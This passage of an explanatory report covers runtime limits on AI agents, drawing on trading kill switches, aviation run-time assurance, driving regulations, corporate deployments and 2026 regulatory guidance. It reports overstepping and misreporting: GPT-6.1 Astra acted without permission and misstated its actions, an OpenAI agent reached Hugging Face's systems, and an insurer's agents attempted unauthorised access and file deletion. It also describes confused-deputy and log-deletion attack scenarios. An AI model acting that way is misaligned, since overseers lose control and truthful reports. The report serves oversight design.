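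The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, adds that a single decision by the firm should be enough to withdraw them. The firm must be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise it would have to stop everything to stop one faulty algorithm. But cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades. A kill switch used halfway through Knight's 45 minutes would still have left the firm with billions of dollars of shares.

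Under RTS 6, a firm may override its limits to send a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request and a designated person must authorise it. This is much stricter than asking the person who wants the trade, who stands to gain from it.

RTS 6 also requires a firm that lets clients trade through its systems to run every client order through its own checks, even if the client has checks too. Only the firm may change the limits. The regulation still leaves much of the assessment to the firm, which reviews its systems once a year, but the review must include a stress test with twice the highest volume of messages from the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed Knight's slow monitoring screen.

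### A simple controller that can take over

A broker can simply refuse an order, but an aircraft keeps moving after a command is refused. Its backup therefore has to act while a safe action is still available, as the water tank's shield does.

Commercial aviation requires strong evidence of safety for any failure likely to occur more than about once in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). Engineers often cannot produce that evidence for neural networks. Run-time assurance removes the need to prove that a complex controller is safe. A monitor checks each command before the controller carries it out, and a backup changes or replaces the command if it would be unsafe.

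The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an advanced controller, a simpler baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, so the system stays safe even if the advanced controller has bugs. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 similarly runs its complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the simpler control laws of the older 747.

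The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. No controller can save it, so the monitor has to check earlier whether the baseline controller could still stop in time. Suppose the car is $d$ metres from the wall and moving at a steady speed $v$, its brakes slow it by $b$ metres per second every second, and the monitor runs every $\tau$ seconds. The baseline controller has to take over as soon as

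$$d - v\tau < \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 metres per second, with a braking deceleration of $b = 5$ metres per second squared and a check every tenth of a second, the car needs 40 metres to stop and travels 2 metres between checks. The baseline controller therefore takes over when the wall is less than 42 metres away. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so the same monitor acts too late.

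Hobbs and colleagues also describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 fighter over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, saw the danger and told the student three times to recover, but could not take control of the student's aircraft. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

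In this case the "complex controller" was a person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning. The system also waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, which keeps false alarms from disrupting missions. The rescue is good evidence that a simple backup can save an aircraft without information about why its main controller failed, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, which might fail in ways that pilots don't.

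ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) turns the method into an engineering standard, mainly for drones. ASTM is not a regulator, so the standard is not binding by itself. It offers run-time assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance" for functions that developers cannot certify in the traditional way. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must still meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, but developers can change the complex function after certification with less need for new approval. That would suit companies that replace the model behind an agent every few months. However, Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

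### When a car may drive itself

Engineers design an automated driving system for particular conditions, such as motorways in daylight, called its operational design domain. According to UN Regulation 171, a driver may disengage from driving only if the system can manage every situation reasonably expected within that domain.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets such limits for cars that keep themselves in lane. The first version, in force from January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The system can switch on only when the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. The road must also be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car must pass a self-check,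 have no relevant faults and have a working data recorder, and the weather must be suitable.

These conditions continue to apply during the journey. If one of them fails, the car normally does the following:

1. It demands that the driver take over, and carries on driving in the meantime.
2. Within four seconds, it makes the warning more insistent, for example by vibrating.
3. If the driver has not responded, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the first demand. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second.
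4. It comes to a standstill and the system turns off. The driver has to restart the engine before using it again.

At a steady 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must therefore demand that the driver take over more than half a kilometre ahead, so that it still has room to stop.

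Regulation 157 also requires the car to check whether the driver can respond. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. Claude Code's approval requests included no such check, and paid testers approved most of the dangerous ones. The car must also have a set procedure for a driver who never responds. A manufacturer must demonstrate all this to an outside technical service before it can get approval for a vehicle type, which is a much stricter precondition than Knight's self-assessment.

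### The driverless vehicle rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules are set out in two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries certify vehicles in different ways. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they were expected to enter into force about a month later.

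Manufacturers have to operate an audited safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after release. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer presents a "safety case", a documented demonstration that the risk is not unreasonable. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained at a meeting in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

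Regulation 157 can set exact times and distances because it covers one task on one kind of road. A system that may have to drive through a city meets too many situations to set such limits for each one. Regulators still require a fallback, now called a "mitigated risk condition", but leave more of the detail to the manufacturer's safety argument and to monitoring.

Stopping is not always safe either. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE pointed out that the proposed text did not require manufacturers to report a fallback stop in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The text also did not define an unsafe place, so a car that stops in the fast lane could count as having completed its fallback.

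### Which parts suit a language-model agent

When it makes payments, the assistant is quite similar to a trading system, and its caps work much like a broker's credit limits. The best place for these checks is just before the money leaves, because Knight's checks ran too early to catch orders that its own router created. RTS 6's requirement that only the provider may change a client's limits also carries over directly, because an agent that can edit its own cap is like a client that can raise its own credit limit.

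A stop function also works for autonomous agents, provided the company can identify which agent started each pending action. The rule that a trading strategy stays off until a designated person restarts it would suit an agent whose actions are repeatedly refused.

The assistant's emails are much harder to limit in this way, because no instrument measures the harm in a text the way an altimeter measures height. A judge can only estimate the harm, and an attacker can mislead the judge, so the Simplex design's clean switching rule no longer applies.

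The fallback is in some ways easier for an office agent than for an aircraft, since an unsent email rarely hurts anyone. But stopping mid-task can be harmful. An agent that stops after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one leaves the customer without a seat. A Simplex design would need a simple, verified controller that could finish the new booking or restore the old one, and nobody has built one for most office work. The best available fallback is usually to hold the task for a person, who, unlike the driver in Regulation 157, may not be available to take over.

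Trading rules can also be short because orders have only a few features that matter, chiefly price, size and quantity. A coding agent's commands can't be reduced to such a short list, but applying least privilege to the agent's task as well as its tools gives it something like a vehicle's operational design domain. For example, a program can check every payment against the task "Pay invoices under 1,000 from suppliers already in the ledger", but "Handle my correspondence sensibly" gives it no definite limits to check.

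## Why companies set limits before they let an agent act

A car maker needs official approval before it can sell a car that steers itself, but a company that puts an agent to work on its own invoices or IT tickets often decides for itself which limits to set first. For its 2026 framework, Singapore's IMDA collected accounts from companies that have made this decision. The accounts from Dayos, OCBC and MSD are self-reported, and none includes the agent's error rate.

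### Dayos, OCBC and MSD

Dayos sells Hero, a platform for agents that automate office work such as IT support and accounting. It replaced its own help-desk software with a Hero agent in 45 days and reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

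| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Propose a solution and adjust it until the user is satisfied |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

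Engineers don't check first-tier actions in advance, but a reviewer regularly audits a sample. Dayos reasons that errors in this tier do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That is doubtful even for password resets, because if the agent resets a password for an impostor who then reads the mailbox, a second reset can't undo the breach.

The agent also judges how urgent and complex each ticket is. If that judgement alone determined the tier, the agent could misread a ticket and make a security change automatically. Dayos does not describe how it enforces the tiers. Denying the agent's account any permission on production systems would prevent it from taking third-tier actions, however it classified the ticket.

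OCBC, a Singaporean bank, gives its agents much less to do. Staff at its private banking subsidiary have to write a memo on where each customer's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from tax submissions, annual reports and property documents, then draft and check the memo. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept a customer. People review the work after the agents assess the financial documents and again before the memo is final.

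A draft has no effect until somebody relies on it, so how much harm it can do depends on the reviewers. If they read as carelessly as the paid testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, a wrong figure could still reach the final memo. A reviewer who has the tax return next to the draft is probably more likely to notice the error, but OCBC publishes no measurements of this.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses agents for work such as clinical documentation. It sorts them into five levels of agency according to what they may do, which data they can reach and how closely people oversee them. Lower-level agents get a quick review, and mid-level agents get an impact assessment. Higher-level agents require a review by the company's systems architects and, where appropriate, testing.

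MSD considers monitoring insufficient at the highest levels of autonomy. It is adding a runtime enforcement layer to the gateway for its AI traffic, and will enable higher levels only after that layer is in place. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a runtime limit as a precondition. It is still a plan, so there is no evidence yet of how well the layer works.

MSD also restricts agents built into other companies' software. By default, these agents can act only within the vendor's own product, because the vendor will have tested them there but may not have tested actions that extend to somebody else's system.

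### The argument for setting limits first

A company is responsible for the actions of the agents it deploys. IMDA takes this position, and customers are likely to agree. A supplier who hasn't been paid, for example, will not accept the excuse that the model selected the wrong account. The deploying company also controls the agent's permissions, so it can usually prevent harm more easily than anyone else. It has less control over an agent that a vendor runs, which is one reason for MSD's default restriction.

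Besides accountability, companies need to set limits before an agent acts because its first mistake may be irreversible, and a rule written afterward would come too late to prevent it. Even actions that look easy to undo can be irreversible. IMDA gives the example of a database change that triggers a contract or a sale. After a sale, the company can correct its own record but still owes the buyer the goods.

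Testing in advance would solve the problem if it could cover every situation. Even a small system has too many. Suppose three agents work together, and at each of four steps each agent chooses one of ten actions. The number of possible runs is

$$(10^3)^4 = 10^{12},$$

or a trillion, before counting differences in the data they read. Most of those runs are probably harmless, but nobody can try them all to find out.

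Finally, an agent can repeat an error quickly. If it misreads a supplier's account number and makes a payment every ten seconds, it makes 360 wrong payments in an hour. Errors can also spread to later steps. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure, which leads to orders that are far too large or too small. A person who reviews the log at the end of the day finds the first error only after it has had these consequences.

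These points strongly support limiting actions that are costly, irreversible or easy to repeat, but they give little reason to limit everything. An agent that only summarises meetings could start with very few rules.

### What a gate saves, and how one large loss changes the result

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 10 are harmful and cost $5,000 each. Without a gate, the company loses $50,000 a month. A gate stops 9 of the 10 but also blocks 200 harmless actions, and each false block costs $20 of somebody's time. The monthly cost is then

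$$1 \times 5{,}000 + 200 \times 20 = 9{,}000.$$

The gate saves $41,000 a month, minus the cost of building and maintaining it. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that each false block costs $20. At $225, the gate would save nothing. Twenty dollars is plausible if an employee only has to click "approve", but a blocked payment that delays a delivery could easily cost more than $225.

The expected cost is higher if there is also a 1 per cent chance each month that the agent proposes an action that would cost $10 million, such as deleting the production database together with its backups. This adds an expected $100,000 a month, so the cost without a gate rises to $150,000. With a gate, the cost is $19,000 if the gate also stops nine in ten of these actions, but $109,000 if it has no rule that covers them. Without such a rule, the gate still stops nine in ten ordinary harmful actions,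 but it prevents only 27 per cent of the total loss instead of 87 per cent.

The rare loss also affects how strict the gate should be. The artificial judge from Ray's analysis of false blocks and misses shows this, with the same costs as before and the assumption that it misses disasters as often as ordinary harm:

| Miss rate | False-block rate | Monthly cost, ordinary harm only | Monthly cost with the rare disaster |
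|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | None | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 20% | 5% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 10% | 11% | $27,000 | $37,000 |
| 5% | 20% | $42,000 | $47,000 |
| 2% | 33% | $67,000 | $69,000 |

When only ordinary harm is possible, the loosest setting costs the least, and the strictest costs more than having no gate. When the disaster is also possible, every setting costs less than having no gate, and accepting more false blocks saves money. These averages probably understate the case for strictness, because they don't account for the risk that a single $10 million loss would bankrupt a company.

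Experience is a poor guide to such losses. The disaster in this example happens about once in a million actions, so at 10,000 actions a month there is an 89 per cent chance that a year passes without it. Judging by that year's records, the middle column would then seem to be the right one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million actions without a disaster. That would take 25 years, and the company will have replaced the model long before then.

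A company can block an agent's access to backups without estimating how often the agent would misuse it. The block interferes with useful work only when the agent has a good reason to use the backups, and most agents never do.

### What other companies report

Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports a survey of 500 companies by the IT services firm Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60 per cent use their most advanced agents only for simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16 per cent have deployed agents across the whole company, and 12 per cent are comfortable giving them broad access to sensitive data. Infosys and HfS conclude that containment, rather than capability, currently limits companies' use of agents.

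The figures fit the claim that companies limit agents before trusting them, but they don't show how companies do it. A company can keep an agent to simple tasks by giving it few tools or by not asking it to do anything else, and neither requires a gate. Infosys also earns money from helping companies adopt AI, so it benefits from a finding that they need better governance. The finding that 88 per cent of companies are reluctant to share sensitive data is harder to dismiss, because that reluctance would seem odd if they trusted their agents' judgement.

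### Insurers and contracts

Insurers could make limits a condition of cover, as they have with cybersecurity. A company that applies for cyber insurance gets a long questionnaire about its safeguards. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers likewise require AI risk management practices in return for cover.

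Insurers have so far taken different approaches to losses caused by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that major insurers have asked regulators to approve AI exclusions in policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. Some would bar any claim resulting from any use of AI. Leading cyber insurers, however, now state explicitly that they cover security failures caused by AI. The law firm Fenwick warns of a gap between policies, where no single policy covers the whole loss. Cyber insurance might cover the loss if an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, but an exclusion might apply if it sends a client bad advice.

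An insurance exclusion gives a company more reason to limit its agents, even if the policy doesn't mention such limits. If the insurer won't cover a $10 million disaster, the company bears the full loss and so has more reason to prevent it.

Direct demands for runtime limits are harder to find. In IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025), Diana Kelley predicts that insurers will probably want companies with agents to have controls that include runtime guardrails. Kelley is the security chief of Noma Security, which sells security for agents. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for insurance professionals, lists what insurers are considering, including governance policies, staff training and access controls. Access controls are the closest of these to a runtime limit, but an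 insurer could accept a password policy as an access control.

Advice to buyers is similarly general. The insurer Chubb, in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, tells companies to document who is responsible for their AI and to tighten contracts with vendors before they renew. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) recommends strict guardrails and knowing where human review is mandatory. This advice doesn't make a gate a contractual requirement. Insurers also have little claims history for estimating how much a gate reduces losses, so they have no good basis yet for offering a discount for one.

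### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of how it acted on its own. The company had planned to release it in October, in ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, to handle more complex tasks with less human help. The model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of whether it follows people's intentions, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

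The tests found problems with "scope authorization". The model continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to reach external tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported which actions it had taken. This misreporting makes the authorization problems harder to manage, because a user who asks the agent what it did may get a false answer, though a log kept by a gate would still be accurate.

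Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). Persistence is a large part of what makes an agent useful, because a model that gives up at the first error message rarely finishes difficult tasks, although it also rarely oversteps.

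OpenAI's decision is evidence that a developer will delay a product over this kind of behaviour, even at some disadvantage to itself. The delay was short, since OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next version, seven weeks later. The decision is weaker evidence for runtime limits themselves. Codex already had a sandbox and an automatic check on actions, but OpenAI evidently did not consider these sufficient reason to release the model, and treated the model's own behaviour as a separate condition for release.

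### Whether limits remove too much of an agent's value

Companies buy agents for work that nobody can fully specify in advance. If they could write down every permitted step, an ordinary program would do the job faster and more cheaply, and would never misread an instruction. On this view, the 60 per cent of companies that keep their best agents to simple, rules-based tasks are paying for a language model to do what a script could do. Agents also complete far fewer tasks under CaMeL's fixed plans, which supports this view.

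Those results show that some limits lower success too much on some tasks. Other gates left task success almost unchanged or raised it, so the finding doesn't apply to limits in general. A cap on daily payments doesn't control how the assistant reads an invoice, finds a discrepancy or words a query to the supplier.

Limits can also make an agent more useful, because a company's alternative is often to give the agent less autonomy, not to run it without limits. MSD, for example, would leave the higher levels of autonomy switched off if it had no enforcement layer. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI makes a related case to Business Standard for using several specialised agents, each with narrow access, instead of one "super agent" with access to everything. The work still gets done, and a wrong decision by one agent does less damage.

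This reply fails for tasks where the agent is useful because it exercises judgment, such as handling someone's correspondence. For these tasks, the company must accept the risk, pay people to review the work, or do without the agent.

### Whether limits create false assurance

A company with a gate may trust its agent too much. In the cost example, the gate cut losses from $50,000 to $9,000 a month. Suppose the managers are so pleased that they give the agent ten times as much work of the same kind. It now proposes 100 harmful actions, the gate misses 10, and with 2,000 false blocks the monthly cost is

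$$10 \times 5{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times 20 = 90{,}000,$$

well above the original $50,000. The company gets ten times the work in return, so this may still be a good bargain. It would be a bad one if the managers had also stopped reading the logs, or had given the agent new tools that the rules don't cover.

Before its router failed, Knight Capital had concluded that its controls complied. More recently, after its agent reached Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

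OpenAI kept the sandboxes, but it now restricts internet access further and monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including training, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Each layer can catch some of what the others miss, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

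The objection is a good reason not to treat a gate as sufficient, but it shows that a company is safer without one only if the gate makes people careless enough to outweigh the harm it prevents. A company can guard against that carelessness by regularly attempting forbidden actions to confirm that the gate blocks them, and by keeping a list of the harms that no rule covers. The list is more important because people get no warning from a working gate when a rule is missing.

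### Rules and trained judgement

One objection to these limits is that a well-trained model handles new cases better than a rule does, because a rule applies even when it no longer serves its purpose. The rule that banned a household robot from all pouring also stopped it from watering a houseplant. A model that took the rule's purpose into account could have allowed the watering. Models are also improving quickly, so a rule that made up for a weakness in last year's model may only get in the way of this year's.

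Anthropic trains its models largely on this basis. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic also asks Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, and a model with flawed values might not be able to tell.

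Even a firm rule in the constitution only shapes what the model proposes, so it can't replace a gate, though the two can work together. The assistant can judge which invoice looks suspicious and decide how to word an email, while the gate keeps payments to each supplier under 1,000 a day. A model with better judgement will reach that cap less often.

How much a company should rely on a model's judgement depends mainly on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone can measure how often it happens. A company can count ordinary mistakes, and if the new model makes fewer than the rule causes, it should drop the rule. Justifying the same decision for a one-in-a-million disaster would take 25 years of records, which don't exist. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a newer model isn't always better behaved. OpenAI found the problem through extensive tests before release, and most companies that deploy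 agents can't test a model nearly as thoroughly.

Fixed rules don't help with a requirement such as "Don't embarrass the company", and for routine emails the agent's own judgement may well be the best safeguard. It makes sense for a company to set only a few fixed rules and use them to prevent losses it could not recover from.

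## What regulators and security agencies ask for

During 2026, security agencies and financial regulators published several texts on how organisations should use AI agents. These agencies and regulators largely agree that an organisation should set limits before an agent starts work, but most of the texts are advice. The binding rules that come closest to requiring runtime limits for agents in general are in the EU's AI Act, and they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

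### Narrow access and low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate issued the most detailed advice on 1 May 2026, jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

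The email and payments assistant fails this test because it reads private correspondence and makes payments that nobody can reliably reverse. An owner who followed the advice strictly could perhaps let it sort newsletters, but not pay invoices.

The agencies nevertheless recommend controls for much riskier work. They say several agents should agree before a moderate-stakes action goes ahead, and a person should also approve high-stakes actions. The agencies probably don't expect every organisation to keep to low-risk tasks, because they note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also want to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

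The protection that several agents provide depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If two checking agents each miss 10 per cent of bad actions and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of bad actions get past both. If they run on the same model and share its blind spots, close to 10 per cent could get past both, and the second agent would add cost but little protection.

The agencies recommend different limits for different stages:

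- **Before implementation:** each role gets the minimum access it needs, credentials expire when the job is complete, and the system runs in a sandbox.
- **At deployment:** the organisation sets deny lists and other hard constraints that the agent can't override. An uncertain agent stops and asks a person by default, and its access grows only gradually.
- **In operation:** a central service checks permission for every request, a person approves high-impact actions in advance, and rate limits interrupt long-running tasks.

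One of their invented scenarios shows why the first stage matters. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the changes and approvals appear to come from a trusted agent. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them.

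Checking permission at every call would not stop this attack by itself, because the agent has permission to approve payments. The organisation would also need narrower permissions or a check on where each request came from. In another scenario, a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because it can write to the whole file system. The agencies recommend keeping agents in areas where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

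Singapore's framework covers similar topics but is more favourable to agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. IMDA advises them to limit risks at the planning stage, for example by restricting the agent's tools and its access to outside systems. The new version adds an overview of how to choose between structural, rule-based and prompt-layer controls. IMDA prefers access controls to prompts, which suggests that it favours limits that still work if the model ignores its instructions.

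Singapore's approach would allow the payments assistant more freedom. Its owner would have to set limits based on how far the assistant's actions reach, whether anyone can reverse them and how much it decides for itself. The tone may differ partly because IMDA promotes the digital industry as well as regulating it, while the cyber agencies exist to prevent attacks.

### When an agent should ask a person

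The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. According to Reuters, the FSB advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee agents more closely where the risk is higher. The FSB strengthened this advice after its June draft, partly because financial firms had become more interested in using agents.

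A firm has to turn "risk-based" into numbers. One way is to require approval when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. If $p$ is the probability that a payment is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, $r$ the share of wrong payments that the approver catches and $c$ the cost of one review, the agent should ask when

$$p\,r\,L > c.$$

If one payment in a thousand is wrong, a review costs $20, and the reviewer catches every error, the agent should request approval for payments above $20,000. If payments to new recipients are ten times as likely to be wrong, the threshold for those payments falls to $2,000.

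The threshold rises if the approver is careless. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and at that rate the $20,000 threshold becomes about $147,000. Between those two sums, approval by such a person costs more than it saves. A firm should still check these payments another way, such as with a fixed cap or a list of known accounts.

The FSB's June draft listed several misconceptions about AI, including the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight. It also warned that people may rely on AI too much. The main change for agents in the final version was a call for more human oversight, which is slightly odd given these concerns. However, asking a person only when a trigger fires should produce fewer requests than asking every time.

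IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale, and recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. It also advises organisations to audit their human oversight regularly and monitor how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

The cyber agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when the agent has to ask for approval. If the model determines which of its own actions are risky, an injected instruction that causes it to classify a payment as routine also stops it from requesting approval.

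In one case in the FSB's draft, people approve rules instead of single actions. A large international bank built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts review every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and, according to the draft, helped cut fraud losses by over 20 per cent in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier.

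It is sensible to have a person review proposed rules, because an analyst can study one rule and test it on past payments, while nobody could review the millions of payments the bank processes each day. But a bad rule, once approved, could block thousands of honest customers before anyone noticed, so the bank still needs a limit on how many payments a new rule may stop. The fall in losses is a result of the whole system and doesn't measure how many bad rules the analysts caught.

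The FSB also dropped a draft guideline that financial firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees". Firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for limits because an agent may follow the wording of a limit but miss its purpose. A manager who tells a new employee not to pay any supplier more than 1,000 a day can expect the employee to understand why, and not to get round the limit by opening a second account for the supplier. The cyber agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. Most employees would realise that the manager didn't mean that.

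Tests at a large life insurer gave the FSB a more concrete reason for concern. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that testers could manipulate the insurer's agents into trying to reach systems they weren't authorised to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this before deployment, so the case supports testing agents before release as well as limiting them at runtime. However, it is a single case, with no figure for how often the agents attempted such actions.

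The FSB's final guidance contains 12 voluntary practices, four for governing the whole organisation and eight for managing AI from selection to use. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a presentation on the draft, describes them as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard. National regulators can still use them when they supervise banks, so a large bank would be unwise to ignore them.

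### When an agent needs a licence in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the UK treat their customers. In late November 2026 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, a page of expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The page creates no new rules but, unlike the FSB's voluntary practices, it explains how existing law applies to agents.

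A company needs the FCA's authorisation to carry out certain activities, whether a person or a program performs them. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that these may include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. Calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt a company. The FCA is most concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

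What an agent can do can affect whether its provider needs regulatory authorisation. Suppose a company sells UK consumers an assistant that only compares savings accounts. If an update lets the assistant move the savings, the company may need authorisation it didn't need before. The FCA warns that some products may come within its scope as they evolve. A company that wants to stay outside that scope could use a gate to block regulated actions, but it would still need legal advice on which actions those are, because even comparing products can be a regulated activity.

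Firms that are already authorised, and their senior managers, remain responsible for their agents even if another company supplied the system. The FCA expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls can manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". A firm could hardly meet this expectation for an agent that moves money if its only control were a log that staff read the next day. But the expectation doesn't specify a payment cap or any other specific rule.

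Firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA has outlined good and poor practice for firms and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

The FCA also asks firms to prepare for agents that belong to their customers. A bank has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments from agents, and who would be liable for them. The service that receives an agent's requests therefore applies some of the limits on what the agent can do.

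For that to work, the bank needs a reliable way to learn what the customer has allowed. A review summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard recommends letting consumers grant agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. The first two closely match the assistant's daily cap and revocation policy. Verifiable authority would let the bank check those limits itself instead of relying on what the agent reports. The UK doesn't yet define an identity for agents, and the review warns that competing private standards may not work together. If they don't, a customer could revoke an agent's access in one system while another continued to accept its payments.

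### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. An agent must meet the Act's stricter requirements if it counts as a high-risk system, which depends mainly on its use. A system can count as high-risk if it is a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also count as high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, credit scoring of individuals, education or the safety of critical infrastructure.

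An assistant that pays a company's invoices is therefore probably not high-risk, even though it can lose a lot of money, whereas an agent that filters job applications normally is. The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, but the exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

Three articles matter most for runtime limits:

- Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate. It must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds defined in advance.
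- Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be made aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist attempts to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, and backup or fail-safe plans are among the ways to make it robust.

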